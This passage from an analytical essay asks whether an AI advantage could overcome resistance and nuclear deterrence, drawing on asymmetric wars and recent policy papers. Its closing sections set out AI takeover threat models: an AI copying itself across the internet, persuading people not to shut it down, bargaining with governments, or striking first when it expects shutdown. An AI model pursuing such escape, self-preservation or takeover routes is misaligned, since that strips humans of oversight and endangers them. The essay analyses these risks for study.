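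A skeptic would dispute the two equal likelihoods. If the gap between the United States and the Taliban was already very large, the defeat in Afghanistan is harder to explain on the view that very large gaps are decisive. Lowering the likelihood under that view to 0.3 would leave that view at 33% and raise the view that no gap is decisive to 65%. An opponent could answer that weak states facing hopeless odds seldom fight, so the list omits many cases in which a very large gap was decisive.

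The 0.02 is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks any clear superiority *in intelligence* wins could say the wars hardly tested this, because the list compares numbers of people and soldiers. With a likelihood of 0.3 instead of 0.02, the first hypothesis would still have a probability of 20%.

All three hypotheses also leave out what the stronger side wants. A large lead might be enough to seize territory but not to govern the people who live there, as Sullivan's results on war aims suggest. The wars should therefore change an estimate more for some kinds of domination than for others.

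### A state with superior AI and rivals with nuclear weapons

The wars are most relevant if a government uses superior AI to rule other countries, because it would need their people to comply. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this point in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He says the United States had unquestionable technological dominance over Vietnam and the Taliban but failed to impose its political preferences on either.

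Unlike China and Russia, however, neither opponent had nuclear weapons. The dispute about AI and world domination is therefore largely about whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents without neutralizing their nuclear deterrents, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralize the deterrents, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher. Aschenbrenner expects the stronger version, a military advantage that would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in Amadori et al.).

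The political scientist James Fearon argues against this in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so having more tanks or a richer economy no longer decides the outcome. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the sides bid by running risks and the weaker side can win if it cares more.

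To escape this, a state would have to destroy all of its rival's weapons in a first strike or stop any that survived. Fearon doubts that AI could make either reliable. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The rival could also add decoys, hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle small ones into the attacker's cities.

Submarines make the task difficult. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so finding most of the submarines is not enough. If an AI had a 95% chance of finding each of six submarines at sea, and the searches were independent, it would have only a 74% chance of finding all six. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do it.

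Winter-Levy describes a rival school, long reflected in American policy, which holds that a first strike doesn't have to be perfect because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, an AI that could find most of an enemy's weapons would make American threats more believable. But how much damage a government would accept is a political question, which can't be settled by improving sensors.

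Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has lasted because a disarming strike costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. Pimpale thinks AI could lower the cost of such a strike by automating the engineering and paperwork that make weapons expensive. The leading state could then afford radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

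Pimpale's numbers leave the conclusion in doubt. In his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold to $100,000, but he forecasts only about a tenfold cut by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. He supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free and other costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require cheaper manufacturing and components, which Pimpale expects.

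A weakness in Fearon's position is that states may not have enough time to respond to advances in AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI greatly sped up weapons research, a rival might find a way to defeat such a submarine before its owner could modify it. Winter-Levy adds that if one state suddenly got better at analyzing the intelligence it already had, others might not see the change and so would not know they needed to respond. Some responses are quick and cheap, such as hanging nets over roads to hide mobile launchers. But Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, accepts that very rapid AI progress could change the situation.

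In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set out both positions and doubt that anyone can settle the question. They suggest that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. If so, neither side should be confident. They also warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

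Rival states might try to stop a superintelligence from being built before this disagreement is settled. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another from building one by threatening to sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The paper adds that it's unclear how much progress by one side should trigger an attack by the other.

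Even if AI ended nuclear deterrence, the leading state would still have to decide to use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy thinks this was partly because its leaders doubted the public would tolerate such an attack. A state that disarmed a rival would still have to govern a large and hostile population.

### AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

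Two recent wars involve strong powers that use AI. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had about 3.5 times Ukraine's population and 4.5 times its active troops. Arreguín-Toft's formula turns this into a ratio of roughly eight to one, enough to make Russia the strong actor. Yet Russia had still not defeated Ukraine in August 2026, when Takahama (2026) asked why in *Why Do Great Powers Struggle Against Smaller States?* His column cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, that Russia launched more than 5,000 one-way attack drones a month in early 2026. These drones are cheap, and Ukraine has to use much more expensive interceptors to stop them. Ukraine also combines AI with its own mass-produced drones to strike deep inside Russia.

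Takahama argues that AI speeds up the fighting without shortening the war, because both armies learn from each attack and adjust. Fearon guesses that AI will tend to help defenders in conventional war, since attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. But he notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. An army that gets a new weapon first can win if the other side doesn't find a counter in time.

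Takahama also wrote that the United States was still struggling to end its war with Iran, in which the AI system Maven helped choose targets. Arreguín-Toft's formula counts population and soldiers, and Iran has enough of both that the ratio of American to Iranian power is only about four to one, below his threshold of five. The war would therefore not be on his list, even though the United States spends far more on its military and has much better technology.

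Both wars are further evidence that a strong power doesn't win quickly just because it uses AI. They are much weaker evidence about superior AI, because both sides in Ukraine use AI, and in Iran people chose the aims and approved the strikes. The systems in these wars find targets and steer drones, and none of them plans a war better than a general staff. Both wars count against the hypothesis that any clear superiority wins, which the older wars had already made improbable, but neither helps decide between the other two.

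### An AI that takes control for itself

The case for nuclear deterrence is weaker if the opponent is an AI. Deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose. An AI running in data centers in several countries might have no city it wanted to protect, and anyone who bombed those data centers would be attacking other people's territory. Fearon limits his argument to states and says he has no considered view about AIs that act for themselves.

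Rendall and colleagues think any analysis of the AI race that ignores this possibility is drastically incomplete. They suggest that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people not to turn it off. They also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that it could send its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. None of this requires an army, so wars between armies are poor evidence about whether it would succeed.

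The wars are more informative about a later stage, in which the AI has to hold territory against people who resist. They are a good reason to doubt that a modestly superior AI could do this reliably. Whether a vastly superior one could depends on whether very large gaps in capability are decisive, which the wars don't show.

An AI might try to hold territory even with a poor chance of success. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation in which people fear losing control, the AI expects them to shut it down, and each side has a reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

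### An AI that is indifferent to human survival

Rendall and colleagues think the most important danger is an AI that harms people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by using resources they need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without malice toward ants.

If an AI doesn't need people to give in, just as people building a dam don't need the ants there to give in, then refusing to surrender would not stop it. A threat to destroy cities would not deter it either, unless it needed something in them.

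An indifferent AI might still have to overcome human resistance while it depended on people for power and repairs. At that stage, the wars are about as relevant as they are to any other AI takeover. Once the AI could run and defend its own factories, its success would no longer depend on whether people obeyed. The defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan would have been about equally likely whether or not such an AI could succeed, so they should barely change the estimate.
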